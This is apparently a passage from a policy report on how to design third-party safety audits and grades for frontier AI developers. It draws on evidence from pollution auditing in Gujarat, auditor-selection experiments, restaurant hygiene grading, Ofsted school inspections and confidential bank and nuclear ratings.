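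*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) gives less reason to think that a certifier's interests match the public's. In its model, a seller learns its quality only through certification, and the certifier's most profitable design leaves some sellers uninformed and the market only partly informed. A regulator seeking the most transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would then take it. Developers partly know their own quality, so they fall between the two models.

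### Separating choice from payment

The lost-fee argument gives more weight to who chooses the auditor than to who pays. Companies that choose their own auditors usually also pay them, and critics tend to blame the payment. But under this argument, an auditor shades its report to please whoever awards the next contract, and the source of the money matters little. If an industry pool paid for each audit while developers still chose their auditors, an auditor that displeased a developer would still lose the pool's fee for the next audit.

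The table applies this to the Bayesian example. It assumes that an auditee that chooses its own auditors can hire three and publish the best result, and that auditors are lenient if pleasing the auditee brings them work.

| Arrangement | Can the auditee shop? | Does leniency bring the auditor work? | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee selects and pays | Yes | Yes | 56% |
| Auditee only selects; a pool pays for each audit | Yes | Yes | 56% |
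| Auditee only pays a fixed fee; someone else assigns the auditor | No | No | 90% |
| Auditee does neither | No | No | 90% |

Real arrangements are less clear-cut. If an auditee that only pays can delay the fee, dispute the bill or buy consulting from the same firm, the auditor again has a reason to be lenient, and the figure falls towards 70%. If an auditee only selects, and grants that don't depend on being chosen fund its auditors, those auditors may all stay sound, and the figure rises to 79%. METR's plan to use its own funds at Anthropic comes close to this, although continued access can also be a reward. A rule against multiple audits would raise the figure in the first two rows to 70%. Whoever takes over the selection may also have its own preferences. For example, a government may want its national champion to look safe. The Gujarat trial, a field experiment with environmental auditors,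 changed selection and payment together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The terms of payment matter as well as the source. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the three main rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them before the analysis, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this stops agencies from inflating ratings but still lets issuers suppress them, so Bolton and colleagues would also make publication compulsory. They warn, too, that an agency that has already been paid gains nothing from careful work. If nobody can observe its effort, its ratings may become no better than a coin toss, and issuers would foresee this and stop hiring it. Assigned auditors on fixed fees therefore need someone to check their work, or they may be careless even if they have no reason to be lenient.

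The "auditee only pays" arrangement keeps most of the advantage that Stahl and Strausz identify. That advantage comes from the seller's decision to seek certification, which the seller can make without choosing the certifier. A developer could volunteer for an audit and pay a fixed price for it while an outside body assigned the auditor.

### Whether bands help a lenient auditor

Models of grading scales mostly assume an honest grader, and *The Credit Ratings Game* has only two grades, so the effect of bands on a lenient auditor has to be worked out from simpler assumptions. This example uses the scales from the previous section and assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a pass is worth 100 to the developer, and each of five bands is worth 25 more than the one below. The auditor raises a score over a cut-off whenever the developer's gain, which the developer can repay in future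 work, outweighs the risk to the auditor. The total overstatement per 100 developers is the number of scores raised multiplied by the developer's gain from each.

| Cost to the auditor of adding points | Favours per 100, pass/fail | Favours per 100, five bands | Total overstatement, pass/fail | Total overstatement, five bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing up to 5 points, prohibitive beyond | 5 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
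| 10 for each point | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 250 |
| The square of the number of points | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 500 |

Bands give the auditor more cut-offs, but each favour is worth only a quarter as much, so the auditor will take less risk for it. In these cases, bands never increase the total overstatement and sometimes reduce it a lot. The first row is probably the most realistic for small favours. When honest auditors differ by 5 points, a back-check score of 58 against the auditor's 61 doesn't prove that the auditor did a favour. In that case, bands would produce four times as many favours, each a quarter of the size.

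Shopping for audits follows a similar pattern. With σ at 5, if developers publish only the best of three honest audits, the number that wrongly pass rises from about 2 in 100 to about 4, and the number placed in too high a band rises from about 8 to about 18.

All of this depends on the steps between bands staying small. If customers treat 60 as a pass mark, the auditor will bias results near that line as much as under pass/fail. A floor rule, under which a low score in one essential area caps the overall result, has a similar effect. If one serious fault limits an otherwise excellent developer to a D, the auditor can raise the result to an A by reclassifying the fault as minor. Back-checkers with limited time should start with the findings that came close to triggering the cap.

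## Experiments on auditors' incentives and on result labels

In the models, an auditor shades its report to please whoever awards the next contract, but we can't learn the size of this effect from models. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best measurement, from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed how auditors got their work and their pay, then checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements.

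### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and made a false report grounds for losing a certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

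The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues put a random half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest received 40,000 or 35,000.

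Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect the checks. These auditors had reported that particle levels in boiler smoke were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and in a narrow range just below the limit at 73%. The back-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or 81%. The table shows how reliable a favourable report was, based on these results. Its last row assumes that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, so the true figures may be lower.

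| | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned, paid from a pool, back-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, by the auditor's report | 84% | 67% |
| Chance that a favourable report was right, at best | 66% | 92% |

Under the old rules, the regulator learned very little from a favourable report, because 56% of readings were within the limit anyway. The figures of 66% and 92% happen to be close to the 70% and 90% in the earlier invented example of a lenient and a sound auditor.

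Better auditors signing up for the new scheme can't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Comparing each firm with itself over the two years, Duflo and colleagues found that the share of readings a firm reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants it had been assigned to. The higher fee was not a windfall, since it exceeded the usual price by 21,000 rupees and they estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000.

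The falsifications were also much larger than the small favours in the previous section, where an auditor raises a score of 58 past a cutoff at 60. Auditors under the old rules understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. For one measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. When nobody repeats the measurement, an auditor risks little more by hiding a large violation than a small one. Bands would then give little protection, since the auditor could choose any band for any client.

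The Gujarat auditors mostly chose a narrow pass, presumably because it drew less attention than an excellent result. A regulator with hundreds of reports could have noticed how many results fell just below the limit. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so no such pattern would be visible in their audits.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

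The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator penalized them far more often. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

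The legal standard was pass/fail, but the regulator's penalties worked more like bands, and the plants responded to the penalties. This supports the earlier point that lower bands encourage improvement only if someone treats a D better than an E. Honest audits alone may therefore not change behaviour. About a tenth of the plants had lost their power or water supply at least once in the year before the experiment, and few AI developers face a comparable threat.

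### Why the trial can't separate choice from payment

Every plant under the new rules had an assigned auditor who was paid from the pool and subject to back-checks, so comparing the two groups measures only the combined effect of these changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A plant that chose its auditor could still look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee, and an assigned auditor with no back-checks could take a bribe.

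The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for trends. Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed then, but the rise suggests that auditors responded to the terms of their pay. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check. Neither result isolates the effect of who pays the auditor.

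The back-checks worked well partly because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. Someone back-checking an AI audit could similarly rerun a capability test on a stored version of a model, or check again whether a release had the required approval. A judgement that the company's safeguards are adequate would be much harder to back-check, since honest auditors may disagree about it.

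### An experiment that separates them

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a laboratory experiment, addresses the question that the Gujarat trial leaves open. Pensamiento and Valdés designed it to imitate audits of how responsibly suppliers behave. Participants played firms and auditors. Each auditor saw incomplete evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, then reported it as one or the other. In the first version, the firm looked at two auditors' past reports, chose one auditor and paid the fee. In the second, the firm paid an auditor whom the computer had assigned at random. In the third, the firm neither chose nor paid the auditor.

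The table gives the share of reports that called the firm good. The last row covers only cases where the evidence suggested the firm was probably bad.

| | Firm chooses and pays | Firm only pays | Firm does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, all cases | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Second study, all cases | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Second study, firm probably bad | 42% | 20% | 21% |

Payment alone made no detectable difference in either study. Auditors who were both chosen and paid were more lenient, especially when the evidence was bad, which is when an audit matters most. The effect was weaker in the second study, where the differences were not statistically significant overall and became clear only when the firm's chance of being good, based on the evidence, was less than one in three.

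Every auditor received the same fee of 60 tokens in each round, and an auditor the first firm didn't pick audited the second. Fear of losing a fee therefore can't explain much of the leniency. The leniency was concentrated among auditors whom a firm had picked, so Pensamiento and Valdés think they were returning a favour. Real auditors also have future fees at stake, so the effect of being chosen could be larger outside the laboratory.

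The firms favored lenient auditors, as the theory of rating shopping predicts. When an auditor had given good reports more than 80% of the time, firms picked that auditor in 65% of cases. They picked stricter auditors in only 34% to 42% of cases.

These results support an arrangement in which the developer pays a fixed fee and someone else assigns the auditor. But the experiment had no version in which firms chose the auditor without paying, so it can't show whether choice alone would cause leniency. That matters for METR's plan to use its own funds for its work at Anthropic. The participants were also about 20 years old on average and met in new groups every round. A professional auditor who works with one client for years may come to see payment differently.

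### Who should do the hiring

If auditees shouldn't choose their own auditors, investors could choose instead. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) tested this in an experimental market by giving investors, instead of managers, the power to hire and fire auditors. Auditors then violated independence significantly less often, and the market produced more economic value. Investors are a natural choice in financial auditing because they lose money when the accounts are wrong. But many of the people whom bad AI safety management would harm are not investors, and an AI developer's shareholders may prefer a quick release to a strict audit.

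A neutral party can also do the hiring, and it need not be skilled at picking auditors. *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley, 2018) compared auditors hired by a manager with auditors hired at random by an independent third party. The third party's auditors did significantly better work, and quality rose further when accurate auditors were more likely to be hired. However, the third party's auditors were also told that they were working on behalf of investors, which may account for some of the improvement.

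Experiments with practising auditors give mixed evidence on whether auditors are less independent when management hires them. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* used responses from 81 auditors in eastern China and found that they were more independent when a regulator appointed them. *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), a working paper based on experiments with highly experienced auditors and preparers of accounts, found that auditors saw management as more powerful when it controlled hiring, and that those who saw it as more powerful were more willing to challenge it. Perhaps experienced auditors push back when they notice pressure. But the link between perceived power and willingness to challenge is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of hiring rules.

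On balance, the experiments support taking the choice of auditor away from the auditee. It is less certain what should replace that choice, especially in AI, where a random draw might be limited to two or three qualified firms that all hope to do other work for the same developers.

### Bias without deliberate cheating

The Gujarat auditors must often have known their figures were false. An auditor judging safety management, however, could favour the client while believing its own report was fair. Murrie and colleagues (2013) tested for this kind of bias in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

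According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experienced forensic experts a two-day workshop on the relevant tests in exchange for agreeing to the paid work. Each expert then used two established instruments to score how dangerous four offenders were. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

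Because the files were identical, neither side could have influenced the result by withholding evidence or choosing an expert with favourable views. An AI developer that chooses its auditor and controls access could do both, and any resulting bias would add to the effect found in the experiment. But the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feeling part of a team, since the experts believed that one side had both retained and paid them.

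The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. This matters for the design of rating scales as well as for auditor independence. An auditor has much more room for bias when judging whether a company has a healthy attitude to risk than when checking whether a named officer approved each release beforehand. A pass/fail verdict based on one broad judgement could therefore be more biased than a five-band rating based on many specific checks, even though it has fewer classes.

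A company can pass a set of specific checks while doing badly at something that isn't on the list. Auditors of frontier AI can't avoid judgement entirely, but they could score factual items separately from matters of judgement, and have a second auditor with no tie to the developer repeat the judgements. If the first auditor's judgements were consistently more favourable to the developer, readers would know to discount that part of the rating.

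In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared participants' public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments.

Pensamiento and Valdés, by contrast, saw no evidence that being chosen made auditors think better of a firm. In the first study, auditors whom a firm had chosen and paid put the chance that it was good at 63% on average, the same as auditors with no tie to the firm. The second study is less clear, with averages of 64% and 57%, though auditors whom a firm had paid but not chosen also averaged 64%. In the first study, the leniency appeared mainly in reports about firms that the auditors thought were probably bad. The findings on auditors'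 beliefs may differ from those of Moore and colleagues because the auditors here had evidence simple enough to turn into a probability, which left less room for self-deception. An audit of safety management involves interviews, incomplete records and disputed technical arguments, so it probably leaves more.

The threat of losing a certificate can deter an auditor that knows it is cheating, but has much less effect on one that sincerely believes its favourable verdict. Removing the auditor's tie to the developer addresses both cheating and sincere bias. Back-checks can also detect both, provided the developer hasn't hired the back-checker.

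### Pass/fail and graded opinions

These experiments concern how auditors reach a result. Readers can also misuse an accurate result, and a finer scale may make that more likely. Bowlin, Pickerd and Rimkus (2025) compared several kinds of audit opinion in a working paper, *The Merits of a Pass-Fail Audit Report*. The 264 participants, recruited online, played six rounds of an investment game in 88 groups, each with a manager, an auditor and an investor.

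In each round the manager learned the true value of an asset, from 1 to 100, and proposed a value to report, which could be above the true value but not below it. The auditor knew only a 40-point range that contained the true value, and could accept the proposal or push for a lower one. The investor then saw the agreed value and the auditor's opinion of it, and decided how much of a 100-point stake to invest. The true value was also the percentage chance that the investment would win, and a win paid one and a half times the amount invested. An investor who wanted the highest average return should have invested the whole stake when the true value was above 66 and nothing otherwise.

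Some groups had a "must-pass" rule, under which the auditor could only call the reported value reasonable. This rule imitates the US requirement that listed companies file accounts with a clean audit opinion. In other groups, the auditor could call the value "reasonable" or "not reasonable", and in the rest, the auditor rated its reasonableness from 1 to 10.

The reported values were about the same under all three rules, but investors used them differently. The correlation between the reported value and the amount invested was 0.56 under must-pass, 0.52 under pass/fail and only 0.12 with the 1-to-10 ratings. Investors who saw these ratings also made worse decisions than either other group, although they had more detailed information.

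Bowlin and colleagues think the investors had trouble combining the two numbers. Investors who saw a high rating tended to invest more, whatever the reported value, even though a high rating of a low value means the asset is worth little and is a reason not to invest. Auditors were also expected to give higher ratings to cautious, low values, so the rating would have encouraged investment when the value discouraged it. With pass/fail opinions, investors reacted to the auditor's verdict only when the reported value was high, which is when it should have mattered.

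This is evidence against one kind of graded result, a scale that describes how far to trust another number. An assurance level does the same in an AI audit, so a reader who makes the same mistake as these investors will count the "3" in "D at AAL-3" in the developer's favour. Auditors should therefore avoid printing a performance grade and an assurance level as two similar-looking scores. A sentence such as "we found serious faults, and are very confident of this" would be harder to misread.

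The experiment is much weaker evidence against grading the developer's performance from A to E. The experiment's 1-to-10 scale had descriptions only for its two ends, whereas each of the five grades could have a written definition. A single performance grade also wouldn't require the reader to combine two numbers. Bowlin and colleagues did not test a scale with every level defined or a single performance grade.

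Investors did no worse under must-pass opinions than under pass/fail, but they still had a reported value that the auditor had helped to negotiate. The public summary of an AI safety audit may contain no comparable number, so this result may not carry over. If developers publish only after they have passed, readers will have little basis for comparing them.

### From paid participants to regulators and insurers

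People's preferences are a poor guide to which format they will use well. Bowlin and colleagues cite a survey of people with an interest in company audits in which 45% supported several levels of audit opinion and 42% supported a 1-to-10 rating of how aggressive management's accounting was. Investors in their own study did worse with a scale of that length. A study that asks people which AI safety label they like, or which labelled product they would buy, would have the same problem, because it could show that a label attracts attention without showing that readers understand it.

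Readers may be better at taking the auditor's independence into account. The thesis *Do Investors Benefit from Increased Auditor Independence and Auditor Expertise?* describes a market experiment in which sellers greatly overvalued an independent auditor at first, while buyers' valuations were close to what the independence was worth. Auditors captured most of the benefit. An AI company might likewise pay too much for the appearance of independence, and its customers could judge how much to discount a result only if they knew who had chosen and paid the auditor.

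The people who will use AI audits differ from ordinary consumers and from participants in an online game. A regulator can read the full report, question the auditor and employ specialists, so it is less likely to confuse an assurance level with a grade than a consumer who may look at a label for a few seconds while comparing prices. If the regulator only has to decide yes or no, the cut-off matters more to it than the number of bands. An insurer can vary its premium by small amounts, so it can use finer distinctions, including an exact score with a margin of error. A board needs the individual findings because it can't learn what to fix from a pass or a B.

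Expertise doesn't guarantee careful reading, though. The forensic experts produced biased scores despite their training. Procurement officials who only have to file a certificate may read it much as a shopper reads a label. Experiments with ordinary participants are therefore most useful for predicting what will happen when people see a grade without its report, and much less useful for deciding what a regulator or insurer should receive.

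## Records from graded inspection in other fields

Inspectors have graded restaurants, schools, banks and nuclear plants for decades, often with much more at stake than in any experiment. Their records also cover the years after a scale is introduced, when the people being graded have learned how it works. Restaurant hygiene has the richest data, because inspectors visit thousands of similar kitchens and many local authorities publish the results.

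### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and inspectors issued the first cards in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but the cards let customers see the results. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter.

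The average score rose from about 75 to 90 by the end of 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) attributed 4.4 points of this rise, less than a third, to compulsory cards. In July 1997 the county had stopped asking inspectors for an overall impression, which could take up to 40 points off a restaurant's score, and this change raised scores by about 8 points. Jin and Leslie attributed another 2 points to a smaller change in the criteria in March 1998.

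Comparing only the averages would have made the cards' effect look more than three times as large as it was. AI auditors will have to revise their criteria often as the technology changes, so their grades will be hard to compare over time unless they score some developers under both the old and new criteria.

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and by 0.7% for those with a B, and it fell by 1% for those with a C. Average revenue was about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B. The county did not fine restaurants for dropping a grade, so this incentive came entirely from customers.

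Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display their cards. Scores there rose by 3.3 points, nearly as much as where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants may have been preparing for a compulsory rule, which most of the cities later adopted. The result is therefore weak evidence that voluntary display works almost as well.

### Why the health finding was disputed

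Restaurant hygiene scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more lenient. Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test which was happening, and found that grade cards reduced admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Their study became the best-known evidence for restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, identified debates about whether to adopt grading and found that officials or commentators had cited the study in 61% of them.

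Ho and colleagues reproduced the result, then showed that it depended on too short a period and a faulty comparison. Jin and Leslie had used admissions from 1995 to 1999 and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. But just before that period, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Infections then fell across the region as egg producers tightened their controls. In 1998 reported salmonella rates fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no comparable fall.

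The second problem was in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie also compared food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. The table shows the change in admissions for each after grading began, converted from the logarithms Ho and colleagues report.

| Hospital admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
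| Food-borne illness | down 17% | down 17% |
| Other digestive disorders | up 8% | up 9% |

These figures show no effect from the grade cards. But the original model assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend in the comparison area. When Ho and colleagues applied it to these data, it averaged the fall and the rise into a single fall of about 5%. Against that average, food-borne admissions in Los Angeles seemed to have dropped unusually fast and other digestive admissions to have risen unusually fast, and the model counted the difference as a grading effect of about 24%. When they let the two trends differ, the effect disappeared.

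The error was smaller when the comparison area was the whole state, as in the original study, and the corrected model still showed a fall of about 18% under compulsory cards. However, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, applied the same model to the rest of Southern California, as if grading had started there too, and found a fall of about 19%. Since nobody had changed the grading rules there, this result means the model cannot show that the cards caused the 18% fall.

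In a reply to the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the decline was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho find this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the decline began in 1994, four years before the cards. An effect that spread from Los Angeles should also have appeared there first, but in the original model it appears across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had not yet reached most of the county's 20,000 restaurants.

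The critics' argument is stronger, although a small benefit is still possible. Salmonella put only about 213 people a year in hospital in Los Angeles, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it still seems that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants got better scores. But nobody has shown that the grades reduced illness in Los Angeles.

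Studies disagree on whether New York City's restaurant letter grades, introduced in 2010, reduced food-borne illness. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found no discernible fall, while a later study, reported in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), linked the grades to fewer salmonella cases. The effect of AI safety grades will be even harder to test this way because the worst outcomes are so rare.

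### Crowding just above the cut-off

If an A is worth $13,000 a year, a restaurant with 89 points has a strong reason to want one more, and the inspector can often give it that point. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) examined about 140,000 Los Angeles inspections from 2014 to 2016. The most common score was 90, the lowest A, and 89 was much rarer.

Some restaurants may do just enough to earn an A, so this does not prove that inspectors bent the rules. Makofske therefore looked at 11 violations for which the inspector deducts either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. If a restaurant has 92 points after its other deductions, the smaller deduction gives it 90 and an A, while the larger gives it 88 and a B. If it has 96, it gets an A either way. An impartial inspector would choose the smaller deduction no more often in the first case than in the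 second. But inspectors chose it 28% to 40% more often when it could lift the grade, even when Makofske compared these restaurants with slightly cleaner ones.

The pattern held for all 11 violations, including poor handwashing, which a restaurant is unlikely to plan in order to score exactly 90. It also appeared at the border between B and C, and the suspect scores were concentrated in certain areas, as would be expected if some inspectors were responsible. Makofske estimates that inspectors improperly raised the grade in up to 4.2% of all inspections, and in up to 27% of those where the choice of deduction could affect the grade. His estimates exclude violations that inspectors saw but did not record.

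In 2017 the county tried to make grading stricter by deducting 3 extra points when a restaurant had more than one 4-point violation. Suppose a restaurant has one 4-point violation and another that the inspector could score as 2 or 4 points. Under the old rule it would get 94 or 92, both an A. Under the new rule it would get 94 or 89, so the inspector's choice decides whether it gets an A. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment* (Makofske, 2025) found that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the rule created a dilemma of this kind.

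The inspectors who responded most to the cut-off were not the most lenient overall, and they seem to have been stricter than others when the grade was not at stake. Some of their colleagues often chose the smaller deduction whether or not it affected the grade. A supervisor who looked only for suspicious scores of 90 would miss these colleagues.

Makofske blames the letter grades and suggests that restaurants post their numerical scores. That would remove the jump at 90, unless customers kept treating 90 as the mark of a good restaurant. AI auditors could instead ensure that the person who rates the severity of a finding doesn't know how close the developer is to a cut-off.

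### When nearly everyone gets an A

In San Diego County, 99.2% of inspections led to a score of 90 or more, which earns an A, according to NBC 7 San Diego. Customers therefore learn almost nothing from seeing an A. Although the scheme has several grades, it resembles a pass/fail test that nearly everyone passes. Publishing the exact scores would help only if differences such as that between 93 and 97 reflected real differences in hygiene.

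New York awarded a wider range of grades, but Ho found that a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. One reason is that inspectors have discretion over scores. Ho reports that they could assign 2 to 28 points for a single violation, and 28 is enough to give an otherwise spotless restaurant a C. Grading also diverted inspectors from the most hazardous restaurants to disputes over grades.

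Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors become more lenient as the day goes on, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. They suggest limiting the number of inspections per day.

Seattle and King County designed their scheme around these problems. Each grade draws on several inspections, and the county adjusts scores within each inspector's area so that a restaurant doesn't suffer for having a strict inspector. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* also describes a randomised trial of peer review among the county's inspectors. An AI auditor could copy the repeated inspections and the peer review, but not the adjustment. If each auditor examines only one or two developers, nobody can tell whether a low grade is due to a strict auditor or a badly run developer.

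In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca found that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only for restaurants with poor scores cut those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. For people making a quick choice, a prominent warning about the worst performers may therefore be more useful than several fine grades for the good ones.

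### Why English schools lost their overall grade

Until 2024, Ofsted, the government inspectorate for schools in England, gave every state school it fully inspected one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. A poor grade could discourage parents from choosing the school and damage the head teacher's career. If a council-run school was inadequate, the government had to order its conversion into an academy, which usually meant handing it to a new operator.

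In November 2022, Ofsted inspectors visited Caversham Primary School in Reading, which had last been rated outstanding. They judged teaching, pupils' behaviour and personal development to be good, but found serious weaknesses in safeguarding, the school's arrangements for protecting pupils from harm. Under Ofsted's rules, such weaknesses normally led to an overall rating of inadequate. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, and the coroner concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death. The coroner also criticised the system for giving the same label to a school that was dreadful in every respect and one that was otherwise good and could fix its problems within weeks. Ofsted inspected Caversham again in summer 2023 and rated it good.

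This result followed from a floor rule. Such a rule is reasonable because excellent teaching doesn't make up for a failure to protect children. But the single-word grade didn't show why the school had failed, and the consequences were the same however quickly the school could fix the fault.

In September 2024 the government abolished Ofsted's overall grade, saying it gave parents little information and was high-stakes for schools. Since November 2025 Ofsted has instead published report cards that grade schools separately in areas such as inclusion, achievement, attendance and behaviour, and leadership. The scale has five points, one more than before, from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Only safeguarding, where a minimum standard matters most, is graded as met or not met.

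An AI auditor could use the same arrangement, for example with a pass-or-fail result for protection of model weights and bands for the rest. This would not remove the stakes of a poor result. Ofsted can still place a failing school in special measures, and newspapers or estate agents can still turn the separate grades into a ranking.

The report cards are too new for anyone to know whether they improve schools. Evidence on the old grades is mixed. Allen and Burgess compared secondary schools that narrowly failed an inspection with schools that narrowly passed, and found that the failing schools' exam results later improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This suggests that a poor grade can help, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the public label from that of the extra inspections and support that came with it.

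Old Ofsted grades were often out of date. The government exempted schools graded outstanding from routine inspection between 2012 and 2020, and when Ofsted reinspected 370 of them in 2021–22, more than four in five lost the grade. Some of these schools had declined and Ofsted's criteria had changed, so the figure doesn't show that the original grades were wrong. But parents had been relying on grades that were, on average, over a decade old. A safety grade for a frontier AI developer could be out of date within months, so it needs an expiry date.

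In a study published in 2017, Ofsted sent two inspectors separately to judge the same primary schools, and they agreed in 22 of 24 cases. That is encouraging, but they had to decide only whether a good school was still good or needed a fuller inspection. The report cards require at least six judgements on a five-point scale, which tells parents more about a school but gives inspectors more chances to disagree. Even if two inspectors agreed 92% of the time on each judgement, and their disagreements were independent, they would produce identical six-grade cards for only about 61% of schools (0.92 to the sixth power).

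### Confidential grades for banks and nuclear plants

Banks and nuclear plants resemble frontier AI developers more than restaurants or schools do. Inspectors have to judge their management as well as their technical condition, and a failure can harm people who have never dealt with the company. The best-known U.S. ratings of both are confidential.

| Graded organisation | Scale | Who sees the grade | What can follow a poor grade |
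|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurants | A, B, C or a number | Everyone | Lost customers |
| English schools, until 2024 | Four grades | Everyone | Fewer applicants, a new operator |
| US banks | 1 (best) to 5 | Directors, senior managers and supervisors | Higher insurance premiums, blocked mergers, legal orders |
| US nuclear plants | 1 (best) to 5 | The plant's owner and its industry peers | Pressure from peers, higher insurance premiums |

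Under the CAMELS system, bank supervisors rate capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They also give each bank an overall rating, which is not an average of the six and gives special weight to management. Supervisors keep the ratings confidential, partly because publishing a 4 could start a run on the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes only the number of banks with an overall 4 or 5, usually 1% to 2% of the total, and their combined assets. These figures protect individual banks because there are thousands of them, but with only five or six frontier AI developers, even a count of poor ratings would reveal a lot.

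Confidential ratings still depend on who gives them. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi could compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The banks had not chosen their examiners, so rating shopping can't explain the difference.

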